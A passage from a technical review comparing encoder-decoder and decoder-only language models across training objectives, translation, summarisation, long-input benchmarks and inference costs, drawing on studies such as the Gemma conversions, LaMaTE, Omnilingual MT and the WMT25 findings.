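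To make this precise, they define sensitivity as the amount by which the result of an attention step can change when one input vector changes slightly. With N input tokens and i output tokens so far, they prove that the following limits each hold with probability at least 1 − δ²:

cross-attention: sensitivity ≤ C × (1/N + √ln(1/δ))

decoder-only attention: sensitivity ≤ C × (1/(N + i) + √ln(1/δ))

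C is a constant and δ is any number between 0 and 1. The limit for decoder-only attention is lower and falls as the output grows.

This is weak support for the argument. A smaller upper limit doesn't mean that the sensitivity itself is smaller, and the second term, which is the same in both formulas, is usually far larger than the first. For N = 100, i = 100 and δ = 0.5, the limits are 0.843C and 0.838C, a difference of less than 1%. The proof also assumes that every token has an equal chance of receiving attention, which isn't true in trained models. Zhang and colleagues found that in the cross-attention of their 4B encoder-decoder model, output tokens repeatedly attended to much the same small set of input tokens. In the decoder's self-attention, tokens attended more to nearby tokens.

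The merged attention in the second-generation Gemma conversions creates the same competition and is a more direct test. It lowered the average score by only 0.3 points, but many of the benchmarks need only short answers, and fading would matter most in long outputs. Fu and colleagues also built a decoder-only model with an extra attention step reserved for the input, and report that it improved translation, summarisation and converting data tables into text.

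Fu and colleagues also identify differences that should favour the decoder-only model. It isn't limited to an encoder's final result, it has to predict the input during training, and it uses the same parameters for input and output. They expect the last two differences to reduce overfitting, which is a concern mainly when training data are scarce.

### The objective depends on the mask

The table shows how many points each of Wang and colleagues' three architectures gained or lost after tuning when span corruption replaced language modelling.

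| Architecture | EleutherAI tasks | T0 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| Prefix decoder | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | +7.1 | +14.8 |

Switching from language modelling to span corruption hurts the causal decoder and helps the prefix decoder and the encoder-decoder model. This makes sense because the evidence for a missing phrase lies on both sides of the gap, and only a model with bidirectional attention can combine the two sides while it processes the input. In the language-modelling rows, the causal decoder predicted every token and the other two models only about half. That may account for part of the contrast, but it can't explain why the encoder-decoder model gained so much more than the prefix decoder.

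Span corruption raises scores by 15 points or lowers them by one on the same tests, depending on the architecture. The difference between the usual encoder-decoder model and the usual decoder-only model therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for architecture and objective.

Mixed objectives seem less sensitive to this. Tay and colleagues found that mixtures of objectives beat a single one in both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. In the decoder-only models, mixing language modelling with span corruption improved the overall score by 16% over causal language modelling alone. Their UL2 objective beat T5's span corruption on all nine tasks, by 43% on average. Tasks with very low baseline scores can easily inflate such averages of relative gains, and the gain on one task was 363%.

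The objective also affects how a trained model responds to a prompt, as Tay and colleagues showed with UL2's task markers. In a one-shot summarisation test, their encoder-decoder model scored 13.5 on word overlap when the prompt used the marker for ordinary short gaps and 8.9 when it used the marker for extreme gaps. The weights were identical, so a low score in such a test can mean that the prompt put the model into the wrong mode.

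### UL2 and prefix language modelling in the Gemma conversions

The Gemma 2 conversions are a more recent comparison of objectives within one architecture. The last pair of columns shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers added a small classifier to the model and fine-tuned it on each task, so these scores measure how well the model represents a text rather than how well it writes.

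| Model | Before tuning: prefix / UL2 | After tuning: prefix / UL2 | SuperGLUE after tuning: prefix / UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B-2B | 49.7 / 50.1 | 46.4 / 42.4 | 88.3 / 90.5 |
| 9B-2B | 55.0 / 52.9 | 49.3 / 45.7 | 90.6 / 91.3 |
| 9B-9B | 63.1 / 63.9 | 62.9 / 61.5 | 91.8 / 91.6 |

Prefix language modelling did better after instruction tuning, and UL2 was slightly better on SuperGLUE for two of the three models. But only the prefix versions used distillation, because matching the teacher's predictions to UL2's rearranged text was too difficult. The table therefore doesn't show that prefix language modelling is the better objective. UL2 had a small lead before tuning in the two balanced models even though it had no teacher.

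Combining prefix language modelling with UL2 did not reliably improve results. Averaging the weights of a prefix model and a UL2 model gave results that were no better and sometimes much worse. Switching from UL2 to prefix language modelling for the last 10% of training improved scores after instruction tuning, but lowered scores before tuning and on SuperGLUE. Switching in the opposite direction generally made results worse.

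The SuperGLUE scores are also a reason for caution about crediting the mask. Before instruction tuning, the converted 2B-2B model scored 88.1 and the original 75.5. The paper attributes the better representations to bidirectional attention. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the scores were 87.9 and 86.2. The original's attention was causal throughout, so this training closed most of the 12.6-point gap without any change of mask.

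### How much retraining it takes to change a model's habits

If the training objective affects a model this much, further training with another objective might reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues trained a causal decoder on 168 billion tokens of causal language modelling, then changed its mask so that all input tokens could attend to one another and trained it on span corruption for another 51 billion. In this second phase, it needed 30% as many tokens as a prefix decoder trained from scratch to reach the same loss. After instruction tuning, it scored 54.9 on T0's tests, while a causal decoder that had used the extra tokens for more language modelling scored 52.0, even when tuned with the new mask. Both scored 52.3 on the EleutherAI tasks.

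The reverse conversion also worked, though it saved less training. A prefix decoder trained on span corruption needed 105 billion tokens of causal language modelling to match a causal decoder trained on 168 billion from scratch. The researchers also tried to turn an encoder-decoder model into a decoder-only one by giving the encoder an empty input and continuing to train the decoder, but they stopped because it learned more slowly than a new model.

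*Seq vs Seq* reports less encouraging results for converting one type of model into the other. It compares pairs of models, called Ettin, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. One model in each pair is an encoder with bidirectional attention that learned to restore masked words, and the other is a causal decoder that learned to predict the next token. Both have the same data, layers and most of the same training settings. Each model was then retrained with the other's attention mask and objective.

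On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the encoders clearly outperformed the decoders. The 150M-parameter encoder scored 89.2, while the 400M decoder scored 88.2. Retraining hardly helped the decoders on this task, and a 400M encoder still beat a 1B decoder retrained as an encoder. In text retrieval, retraining brought a 400M decoder to 41.4, close to the encoder's 42.2. On a set of tasks usually given to generative models, the original decoders beat the retrained encoders, and the gap grew from almost nothing at 68M parameters to more than 6 points at 1B.

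These conversions may have fallen short because they involved too little retraining. The 50 billion extra tokens added only about 2.5% to the Ettin models' training, and the 1B models got about a third of that. Wang and colleagues added 30%, and the Gemma conversions added about 25% or more. *Seq vs Seq* mentions a study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) in which training on causal language modelling and then on predicting masked words worked better than predicting masked words throughout. That study used only 100 billion tokens, and the Ettin researchers suspect that causal language modelling has an advantage when data are limited because every token counts towards the loss.

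The results for individual tasks are less consistent than the averages. At 400 million parameters, the encoder beat the decoder on the ARC science questions, 35.6 to 33.6, even though Zhang and colleagues found decoder-only models better on ARC. The decoders scored far higher on TriviaQA, which fits the pattern of better factual recall in models trained with causal language modelling. Among the 1B models, the encoder retrained as a decoder beat the original decoder on computer science exam questions, 37.0 to 27.0, but did worse on arithmetic word problems, 18.9 to 32.0.

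The two models in each Ettin pair differ in both attention mask and training objective, and neither has a second stack. The suite therefore shows that changing the mask and objective together can matter more than doubling model size on some tasks, but it can't show which of the two changes is responsible.

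## Do translation and summarisation favour encoder-decoder models?

Encoder-decoder models are slightly better at translation when both types of model are trained only on translations. This advantage shrinks as models grow, and changing a decoder-only model's loss and attention mask can remove most of it. The translation systems that people rated best in 2025 were large decoder-only models. Small encoder-decoder models are still competitive for some languages with little data, and where speed matters. In summarisation, encoder-decoder models did slightly better in early comparisons, but bidirectional attention explains little of the difference.

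### Why the rule seems plausible

In translation and summarisation, the whole source text is available before the model writes its first word, so an encoder can use bidirectional attention over it. In a causal decoder, a source word can affect only the representations at its own position and later ones.

The output also has to stay faithful to the source. Fu and colleagues expected a decoder-only model to attend less to the source as the output gets longer, because it divides its attention between source and output tokens.

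Faithfulness means different things in translation and summarisation, though. A translation has to render everything in the source, roughly phrase by phrase, whereas a summary leaves most of it out, and much of the difficulty is choosing what to keep. An architecture that helps with one task may therefore not help with the other.

### Models trained only for translation

Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, trained both families on nothing but sentences paired with their translations. Their encoder-decoder models had from 1 to 26 layers per stack. They gave the decoder-only models equal numbers of parameters by adding layers or widening the feed-forward networks, and fitted the results to the formula

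loss(N) = α × (N₀/N)^p + L∞

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ is a constant, p measures how fast the loss falls with size, and L∞ is the loss that remains at any size.

Architecture mattered most in small models. As size increased, prefix decoders reached about the same quality as encoder-decoder models. Causal decoders trained only to predict the translation ranked next in quality, and causal decoders that also had to predict the source sentence remained clearly worse. The pattern was similar with 41 million English–French sentence pairs and with 2 billion English–German ones.

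The researchers also trained models of about 412 million parameters on OPUS-100, a collection of translations covering 100 languages. The table gives BLEU scores for the deeper versions of the decoder-only models. The last two columns cover language pairs missing from the training data and include the share of outputs in the right language.

| Model | From English | Into English | Into English, low-resource | Untrained pairs | Right language |
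|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 29.2 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 4.8 | 24% |
| Prefix decoder | 28.8 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 41% |
| Causal decoder, loss on translation only | 28.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 7.3 | 40% |
| Causal decoder, loss on source and translation | 21.7 | 24.7 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 26% |

The ordinary causal decoder, in the last row, is more than 7 points behind the encoder-decoder model. Most of that gap comes from training the decoder to predict the source as well as the translation. Removing the source from the loss raised its scores by 6.5 points when translating from English and 6.7 when translating into English. Bidirectional attention added another 0.5 and 1.0 points, and the encoder-decoder model was 0.4 and 0.7 points ahead of the resulting prefix decoder.

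This penalty for predicting the source may not apply to large language models. A 412-million-parameter model handling 100 languages has little spare capacity, so learning to predict source sentences competes with learning to translate them. A large language model has far more capacity, and it learns languages by predicting text.

The encoder-decoder model's lead over the prefix decoder was larger for low-resource languages (those with fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs). In translation into English, it led by 1.6 points for these languages and by 0.3 for languages with more than 900,000 sentence pairs. On language pairs that the models had not been trained on, the prefix decoder did better, mainly because the encoder-decoder model often wrote in the wrong language. The encoder-decoder model still usually had lower perplexity on correct translations, meaning that it assigned them a higher probability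 than the prefix decoder did, even though it was worse at generating them.

Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that developers should keep using the encoder-decoder architecture for major language pairs and small on-device models, and consider the decoder-only architecture for very large multilingual systems.

### A language model as the encoder

These models were trained only on translations, whereas developers now usually start from a pretrained language model. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one as the encoder of a translation system called LaMaTE. The encoder is Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The decoder is new and has only eight layers, with vectors a quarter as wide. An adaptor between them combines the outputs of several groups of Llama's layers, reduces their width, and passes them through eight more layers with bidirectional attention. The adaptor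 and decoder together have fewer than 500 million parameters.

The researchers first kept Llama fixed and trained the adaptor and decoder on 40 million sentence pairs matching English with German, Czech, Russian or Chinese. They then trained the whole model on 239,000 examples of five translation tasks.

They compared LaMaTE with several decoder-only models, including Llama 3 8B tuned on the same 239,000 examples, and with three kinds of encoder-decoder model:

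- NLLB-3.3B is a version of Meta's NLLB, which translates among 200 languages.
- mT5-Large is a multilingual version of T5 with 1.2 billion parameters, which the researchers tuned on their own data.
- The third kind had no pretraining and learned from 161 million sentence pairs. The better of the two versions had 40 encoder layers and 8 decoder layers.

The table gives COMET scores, which come from a model trained to predict human ratings. A dash means the system could not take the task's extra input, such as a list of required terms.

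| Task | LaMaTE | Llama 3 8B, tuned | NLLB-3.3B | mT5-Large | From scratch, 40 + 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences | 82.3 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Specialist domains | 84.7 | 84.6 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| Whole documents | 84.3 | 83.8 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Translation with required terms | 83.4 | 84.0 | – | 81.8 | – |
| Correcting a draft translation | 88.6 | 88.6 | – | 85.9 | – |

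LaMaTE and the tuned Llama 3 score within a point of each other on every task. The older encoder-decoder models are also close on general sentences, but they fall far behind on whole documents. Architecture can't explain that gap, since LaMaTE is an encoder-decoder model too. Training is a more likely explanation, because LaMaTE's second stage included documents, while the older models were trained from scratch on sentence pairs alone.

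LaMaTE was clearly worse at following instructions to use particular terms. It used the required term 75.6% of the time, against 87.5% for the tuned Llama 3 and 76.9% for mT5-Large. Some decoder-only models of similar size also did slightly better on individual tasks. For example, ALMA-7B scored 83.2 on general sentences and Aya-23-8B scored 85.0 on documents.

LaMaTE nearly tied with the tuned Llama 3, but Llama 3 never trained on the 40 million sentence pairs and might have scored higher if it had. LaMaTE's clearer advantage is efficiency. It generated translations 2.4 to 6.5 times faster than Llama 3 8B, and its key-value cache was 75% smaller, which is consistent with its decoder having a quarter as many layers.

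LaMaTE's results also cast doubt on the usual explanation for why encoders suit translation, which is that their attention is bidirectional. The model's large encoder keeps Llama 3's original causal mask, so only the adaptor's layers are bidirectional, and removing them lowered scores by just 0.3 COMET points and 0.5 BLEU. Luo and colleagues also tried two decoders without cross-attention, which lowered scores by 0.7 and 0.8 COMET points and 1.5 and 2.3 BLEU. LaMaTE therefore benefits mostly from the decoder's separate access to the source, and much less from bidirectional attention in the encoder.

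### Dropped and invented words

Luo and colleagues also measured faithfulness more directly. They matched the words of each source text with those of its translation, then counted unmatched source words, which suggest omissions, and unmatched words in the translation, which suggest additions. They also counted translations in the wrong language. When translating from English, LaMaTE and mT5-Large did better on all three measures than Llama 3 8B and TowerInstruct-7B, another decoder-only model.

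The researchers suggest that cross-attention keeps the output tied to the source, much as Fu and colleagues had argued. But training could also explain the result, since LaMaTE was trained on far more translations than Llama 3. A good free translation can also leave words unmatched, so the measure may reward literal translation as well as faithfulness.

The result on output in the wrong language also conflicts with the 2022 result, in which the encoder-decoder model made this mistake more often than the prefix decoder. The 2022 test used language pairs that the models had never trained on, while LaMaTE was translating into languages it had been trained to produce. Writing in the right language may depend more on that training than on the architecture.

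### Two translators built from the same language model

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It describes a decoder-only model and an encoder-decoder model that Meta developed to translate from some 1,600 languages. Both started from Llama 3 and share a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and much of their training data.

The decoder-only model, OMT-LLaMA, is Llama 3 further pretrained on multilingual text and translations, then instruction-tuned. The encoder-decoder model, OMT-NLLB, has an encoder that also came from Llama 3 and represents sentences from different languages in a common space. Both come in a version with 3 billion parameters, and OMT-LLaMA also comes in 1B and 8B versions.

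The table shows ChrF++ scores on BOUQuET, a test set covering 275 languages. ChrF++ measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translation in short sequences of characters and words. Resource level refers to the language other than English.

| Direction and resource level | Decoder-only, 3B | Encoder-decoder, 3B | Decoder-only, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, high | 64.4 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
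| Into English, medium | 54.6 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| Into English, very low | 28.0 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Into English, zero | 22.3 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| From English, high | 59.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| From English, medium | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| From English, low | 28.7 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| From English, very low | 16.8 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| All directions | 36.2 | 36.6 | 36.7 |

At 3 billion parameters, the encoder-decoder model is 0.4 points ahead of the decoder-only model overall. Its lead is largest when it translates from English into high- and medium-resource languages. It is behind in low-resource languages, partly because it does not officially support some of them as output. The decoder-only model with 8 billion parameters is about level with it overall. On FLoRes+, another multilingual test set, the encoder-decoder model scores 50.9 and the 8B model scores 49.4.

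OMT-NLLB can translate out of almost any language but into only about 250, while OMT-LLaMA can write about 1,000. This limit probably reflects how Meta trained OMT-NLLB, since having both an encoder and a decoder does not in itself prevent a model from learning to write more languages. OMT-LLaMA can also follow varied instructions and learn from examples in the prompt, which OMT-NLLB has not been trained to do.

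Alastruey and colleagues suggest that separate encoder and decoder modules may help a model understand unfamiliar languages, but they do not attribute the differences in quality to architecture alone. The training tasks also differed. OMT-LLaMA was trained on language modelling alongside translation, while OMT-NLLB was trained to reconstruct text. OMT-LLaMA's data were less evenly spread across languages, and the models may have retained different amounts of Llama 3's knowledge.

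### Parallel text and general pretraining

Training made a much larger difference than architecture in the same tests. The original Llama 3 8B averaged 25.6 on BOUQuET. Further training on multilingual text and translations, with a larger vocabulary, raised this to 36.7. That gain of 11 points is more than 25 times the gap between the two 3B models. In translation from English, scores rose most for medium-resource languages (19.8 points) and low-resource languages (17.7), and less for high-resource (8.0) and zero-resource languages (4.4).

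Specialised training can also let a small model match or beat a much larger one. OMT-LLaMA's 1B version scored 33.5, slightly above the 32.9 of the general-purpose Llama 3 70B. The older NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters, scored 48.6 on FLoRes+, ahead of Gemma 3 27B with 44.8 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with 43.6. NLLB-200's lead came from languages with less data. In translation from English, Gemma 3 scored higher than NLLB-200 for high-resource languages (58.6 against 57.2) but lower for very low-resource ones (26.4 against 32.5).

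An experiment with three encoder-decoder models helps separate the effects of the two kinds of data. Luo and colleagues trained LaMaTE, mT5-Large and a model without pretraining on the same 55 million sentence pairs, covering 99 languages, and used BLEU to score their translations into English.

| Resource level | LaMaTE | mT5-Large | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.1 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
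| Medium | 32.1 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| Low | 26.2 | 27.5 | 21.0 |
| Very low | 21.7 | 24.6 | 16.6 |

The model without pretraining slightly outperformed mT5-Large when trained on plenty of parallel text, but scored 8 points lower when trained on very little. General pretraining therefore matters most for languages with few translations to train on, and it helps more if the pretraining data included those languages. Luo and colleagues attribute LaMaTE's lower scores in the bottom two rows to Llama 3 having been trained on little text in these languages. Someone comparing one decoder-only model with one encoder-decoder model could easily mistake such a difference in pretraining for an effect of architecture.

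### Human ratings at WMT

Automatic scores do not show whether people would prefer the same translations. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a competition in which annotators judge the entries. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 entries from participants and 24 systems that the organisers added.

Most participants used decoder-only language models. Three entries used only an encoder-decoder model, and none scored well enough on automatic metrics to reach the human evaluation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged.

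The organisers also entered NLLB with 3.3 billion parameters, which reached the human evaluation for three language pairs. Annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100.

| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 7B | Gemma 3 | NLLB, 3.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 1.7 | 56.0 (27B) | 75.6 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 16.5 (12B) | 24.1 |
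| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 | 92.2 | 74.8 (12B) | 53.5 |

NLLB does best in Bhojpuri, a language spoken mainly in northern India and Nepal. It scored higher there than Gemma 3 27B and Command A, a decoder-only model with 111 billion parameters that got 72.6. In Serbian, it was well behind decoder-only models much smaller than these two. Much depends on the choice of languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT, for example, came close to Gemini in Serbian but failed almost completely in Bhojpuri.

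These ratings cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Gemini is a commercial model that reasoned before it answered, while NLLB is small and several years old. The test passages were also long, averaging around 100 words or more, and NLLB had lost nearly 8 COMET points when Luo and colleagues tested it on documents instead of sentences.

The competition does show that automatic scores can be misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores for all but one language pair, but people preferred other systems in most languages. Its developers had trained it using some of the same kinds of metric. For Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first on automatic scores but received a human score of 3.2, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that such metrics easily miss. Differences of a point or less in COMET,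 like those between LaMaTE and Llama 3, are therefore weak evidence about which translations people would prefer.

Encoder-decoder models were still in use at the 2026 conference, mainly for languages with little data. In the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, six papers from the competitions for Indian languages and for Arabic paired with other Asian languages name NLLB, an encoder-decoder model, in their titles, while no title from the general competition does. The titles show which models teams chose to build on, but not how well their systems did.

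After instruction tuning, the first converted Gemma models also translated worse than their decoder-only originals, although they did better on most other tests. Across these comparisons, which family translates better varies with the language, the training data and model size.

### Summarisation

Early comparisons of summarisation also favoured encoder-decoder models. In the series of T5 models, bidirectional attention brought most of the gain in translation but less than a fifth of the gain in summarisation, where changing the training objective mattered most. This is possibly because news articles usually put the main facts first, so a model can often write an acceptable summary from the opening sentences. It then matters less whether the vectors for those sentences reflect what comes later.

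BART's lead in predicting news summaries may also be due to its training objective, which differed from that of the causal language model it beat. In the experiments with Wikipedia articles, the encoder-decoder model led by only 0.6 points of ROUGE-L, and a decoder-only model that could take longer inputs scored higher.

These scores all measure perplexity or overlap with a reference summary, and neither is a good test of faithfulness. A summary that changes "profits rose to 12 million dollars" to "profits fell to 12 million dollars" still matches five of the six words. A fluent, faithful summary can also score low because it selects different facts from those in the reference. The WMT ratings are a reason to take this problem seriously, since automatic scores failed for translation even though the source constrains a translation far more than it constrains a summary.

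A proper test of the rule would therefore need to measure quality and faithfulness separately. Researchers could tune a decoder-only model and an encoder-decoder model of equal size, both built from the same language model, on the same articles and summaries. Annotators could then rate how useful each summary is and check each of its statements against the article. If the encoder-decoder model's summaries contained fewer false statements at every length, that would support the idea that cross-attention keeps the output faithful. If they only matched the reference wording more closely, the lead in the early comparisons would be weak evidence about which family writes better summaries.

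## How do the families compare on long inputs and running costs?

At equal parameter counts, an encoder-decoder model needs less compute when the input is long and the answer is short. Gemma models converted to encoder-decoders also beat their decoder-only originals on most tests with long inputs. Decoder-only models need less compute in long conversations because they can reuse their work on earlier turns. The two families score about equally in matched comparisons, so such practical differences explain the dominance of decoder-only models among open models better than quality does.

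### Texts longer than the training sequences

A model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens can process longer ones, because its position encoding is a formula that gives a value for any distance between two tokens. But the model has not learned to use distances above 2,047. Extrapolation is the ability to predict accurately on sequences longer than those in training.

Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on long inputs for the models they had trained from scratch. The decoder-only models' perplexity stayed fairly stable up to about 4,096 tokens, twice their training length, and then rose sharply, with faster increases in larger models. The encoder-decoder models' perplexity rose more smoothly at every model size, but it was often higher than that of the decoder-only models on texts shorter than 4,096 tokens.

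This mainly tested long outputs. The encoder received at most 1,024 tokens, as in training, and the decoder predicted the rest. The smoother curve is therefore evidence about the decoder, and doesn't show how well the encoder would handle a long document.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined attention in eight texts, each with 512 tokens of input and 7,680 tokens to predict. For the token at position t, they added up the weights on the token itself and the four before it:

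local attention(t) = w(t, t) + w(t, t−1) + w(t, t−2) + w(t, t−3) + w(t, t−4)

The researchers averaged the attention weights over all layers, heads and texts. Tokens normally give much of their attention to close neighbours, but this share shrank at later positions in both families, and more so in the decoder-only models. The researchers call this shrinkage "locality decay". The probability of the correct next token also tended to fall at later positions, and in the decoder-only models it dropped sharply at some position.

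Some decay is expected, because a token at position 8,000 divides its attention among eight times as many tokens as one at position 1,000. The measurements also can't show whether the decay causes the poor predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cross-attention, which keeps attending to the same few input tokens, may help the encoder-decoder models use distant information, but they acknowledge that the reason is unclear.

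### Finding information in a long input

Perplexity is a weak test of how well a model uses a long text, because the last few sentences are often enough to predict the next word. The RULER and MRCR benchmarks test this more directly. RULER consists mostly of artificial tasks, such as finding a number that appears once in a long filler text. In MRCR, the model must reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation that contains many similar requests, such as several for poems on the same subject.

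Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues ran both benchmarks on Gemma 3 4B and on T5Gemma 2 4B-4B, the encoder-decoder model they had made from it. The inputs were about 32,000 (32K) or 128,000 (128K) tokens.

| Test | Gemma 3, before tuning | T5Gemma 2, before tuning | Gemma 3, after | T5Gemma 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 32K | 66.8 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 83.1 |
| RULER, 128K | 51.7 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 39.5 |
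| MRCR, 32K | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| MRCR, 128K | 37.8 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 57.7 |

The converted model scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons, although its additional training used inputs of at most 16K tokens. The exception is RULER at 128K after instruction tuning, where it falls from 6 points ahead to 7 points behind.

That reversal probably comes from the tuning, since the same architecture had scored 57.6 before tuning. The smaller converted models' scores on RULER at 128K also fell, from 35.1 to 6.4 at 1B and from 25.5 to 11.2 at 270M. Their tuning was brief and may have included few very long inputs. But the 4B model's score on MRCR at 128K rose by 18 points during the same tuning, so it can't have lost all ability to use long inputs.

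The comparisons at 270M and 1B favor the encoder-decoder models much more but are less fair. Before tuning, the converted 1B model scored 69.2 on RULER at 32K and 35.1 at 128K, compared with 23.3 and 7.0 for the original. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues describe the two smaller original models as limited in context length. The converted models then trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, in sequences with up to 16K tokens of input and 16K of output. A decoder-only model might also have improved a great deal with that training, but the researchers did not publish that comparison.

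An encoder alone does not make a model good at handling long inputs. T5Gemma 2B-2B and 9B-9B, from the first generation of converted models, had trained on inputs of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. They scored 0.2 and 0.0 on RULER at 32K before tuning, and 35.3 and 46.0 on MRCR at the same length. MRCR gives partial credit for text that resembles the right reply, so a model can get a respectable score without being able to find a specific fact.

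Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues attribute the second generation's results to the encoder's dedicated parameters and bidirectional attention, and to the decoder's access to the encoder's finished representation of the input. Part of the converted model's advantage over Gemma 3 may instead come from wider access to the input. Its decoder can attend to the whole input in every layer, while Gemma 3 saves memory by letting tokens attend only to nearby tokens in five of every six layers. The advantage might therefore be smaller against a decoder-only model with full attention in all its layers. Wider access also takes more memory, because the decoder needs keys and values for the whole input in every layer instead of one in six.

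### Reading, writing and the key-value cache

A decoder-only model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. An encoder-decoder model instead begins with a single pass through its encoder, as the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

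In both families, a key-value cache spares the model from computing the keys and values of earlier tokens again for each new one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cache the Encoder Within*, give the figures for Qwen3-8B, a decoder-only model with 36 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 144 KiB per token

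An input of 128K tokens therefore needs 18 GiB of cache, more than the model's 8 billion parameters take up at the same precision.

An encoder's output is much smaller. One vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Qwen3-8B, takes 8 KiB. But the decoder's cross-attention must turn these vectors into keys and values in each layer. The decoder can either recompute them for every new token or store them, which again requires a cache for the input. The memory saving therefore depends largely on how many layers the decoder has.

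### A ten-turn conversation and a long document

In a conversation, the application normally sends the model everything said so far along with each new message. Each request therefore begins with the text of the previous one, and a causal model can reuse its cache for that text. *SwiftCache* (2026), which describes a system for serving conversations, calls this prefix caching. Requests from different users can also share a cache when they begin with the same instructions.

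Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with a 100-token message and a 100-token reply. The causal model already has the earlier messages and replies in its cache, so it reads only the new 100-token message at each turn, or 1,000 tokens in all.

A bidirectional encoder cannot reuse its work in this way. A token in the first message can attend to the whole input, so its vector changes when the input grows. The encoder has to read 100 tokens at the first turn, 300 at the second and 1,900 at the tenth. Over n turns, that is

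100 + 300 + … + 100 × (2n − 1) = 100 × n²

or 10,000 tokens for ten turns. A prefix decoder has the same problem if it applies bidirectional attention to the whole conversation.

The result differs for a single 10,000-token document with a 100-token answer, because there is no earlier computation to reuse. The table compares the two cases at equal parameter counts, assuming two operations per parameter per token.

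| | Decoder-only, 8B | Encoder-decoder, 4B + 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: tokens read | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversation: tokens written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversation: operations | 32 trillion | 88 trillion |
| Document: tokens read | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Document: tokens written | 100 | 100 |
| Document: operations | 162 trillion | 81 trillion |

The encoder-decoder model needs nearly three times as much compute as the decoder-only model for the conversation but half as much for the document. The decoder-only model's advantage in the conversation depends on keeping its cache in memory between turns. If the provider deletes the cache, the decoder-only model also has to read 10,000 tokens, and its compute for the conversation is 176 trillion operations.

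Developers can also avoid the repeated reading in an encoder-decoder model by giving the encoder a document once and having the decoder handle the conversation about it, since the decoder is causal and can keep its cache. The model would need training for this, because the usual objectives don't prepare its decoder for messages from a user.

Decoder-only models can also use some of their layers as an encoder. Liu and colleagues use the lower 12 layers of Qwen3-8B to encode a document in separate chunks of 512 tokens, and store one vector per token. For each question, the upper 24 layers, which the researchers adapted for this purpose, read the stored vectors of the most relevant chunks.

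This shortened the prefill for about 6,500 tokens from 932 to 664 milliseconds, but accuracy on a set of RULER tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.1%. When the researchers stored the output of layer 18 instead, prefill took 500 milliseconds, but accuracy fell to 55.4%. With the time to write the answer included, the system with 12 stored layers was 7% to 9% faster than reading the same text again. Such a system is worthwhile only if users ask many questions about the same documents.

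### Measured speed

Operation counts are an imperfect guide to speed. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* gives communication between chips, caching and token-by-token generation as reasons the two can differ.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues agree with the operation counts in this case. Processing one example at a time on two of Google's TPU v5p chips, their encoder-decoder models handled more examples per second than decoder-only models with the same number of parameters, in training and use. The advantage grew with model size. At 8 billion parameters, a new token passes through 14 decoder layers in the encoder-decoder model and 32 in the decoder-only model.

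The encoder-decoder models converted from Gemma 2 can be compared with the originals at similar compute. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* reports average answer times on 200 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, run one at a time. The 2B-2B and 9B-9B models took about as long as the 2B and 9B originals. The 9B-2B model, which has a 9B encoder and a 2B decoder, was about as fast as the original 2B model. After tuning, it solved 73.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 58.0% for the original 2B model.

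GSM8K suits the 9B-2B model because the large encoder reads the short question in one pass and the small decoder writes the longer solution. On a 10,000-token document, reading would take up more of the time, and the 9B encoder needs about four times as much compute per token as the 2B model. The 9B-2B model also needs memory for 10.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, compared with 2.0 billion for the 2B model.

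Other systems divide the work in a similar way. In *Think Big, Generate Quick*, Bergner, Skliar and colleagues (2024) used a large model to encode the prompt and a small one to write the answer. This made generation up to four times as fast, and scores on translation and summarisation fell by only 1% to 2%. LaMaTE, the translation system with a Llama 3 encoder and a small decoder, is fast for the same reason.

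### Small devices

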